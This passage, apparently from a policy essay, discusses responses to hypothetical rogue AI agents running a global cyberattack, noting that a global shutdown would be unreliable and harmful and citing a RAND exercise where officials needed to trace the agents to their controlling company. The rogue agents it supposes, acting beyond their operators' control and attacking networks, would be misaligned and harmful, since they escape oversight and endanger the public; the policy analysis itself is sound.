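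None of them is a reliable solution, according to the summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). It is very uncertain whether any of them would work, and each would cause catastrophic collateral damage and face serious practical obstacles. A global shutdown fails the eviction constraint even if it stops the rogue, because it also takes away the network that the honest agents and the people responding to the emergency depend on.

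The scenario is hypothetical, but governments would first face the more ordinary difficulty of finding out who was behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue agents, and this was one of their main needs. If they could trace the agents to a company that still controlled them, they could ask that company to stop them without disconnecting anyone else.
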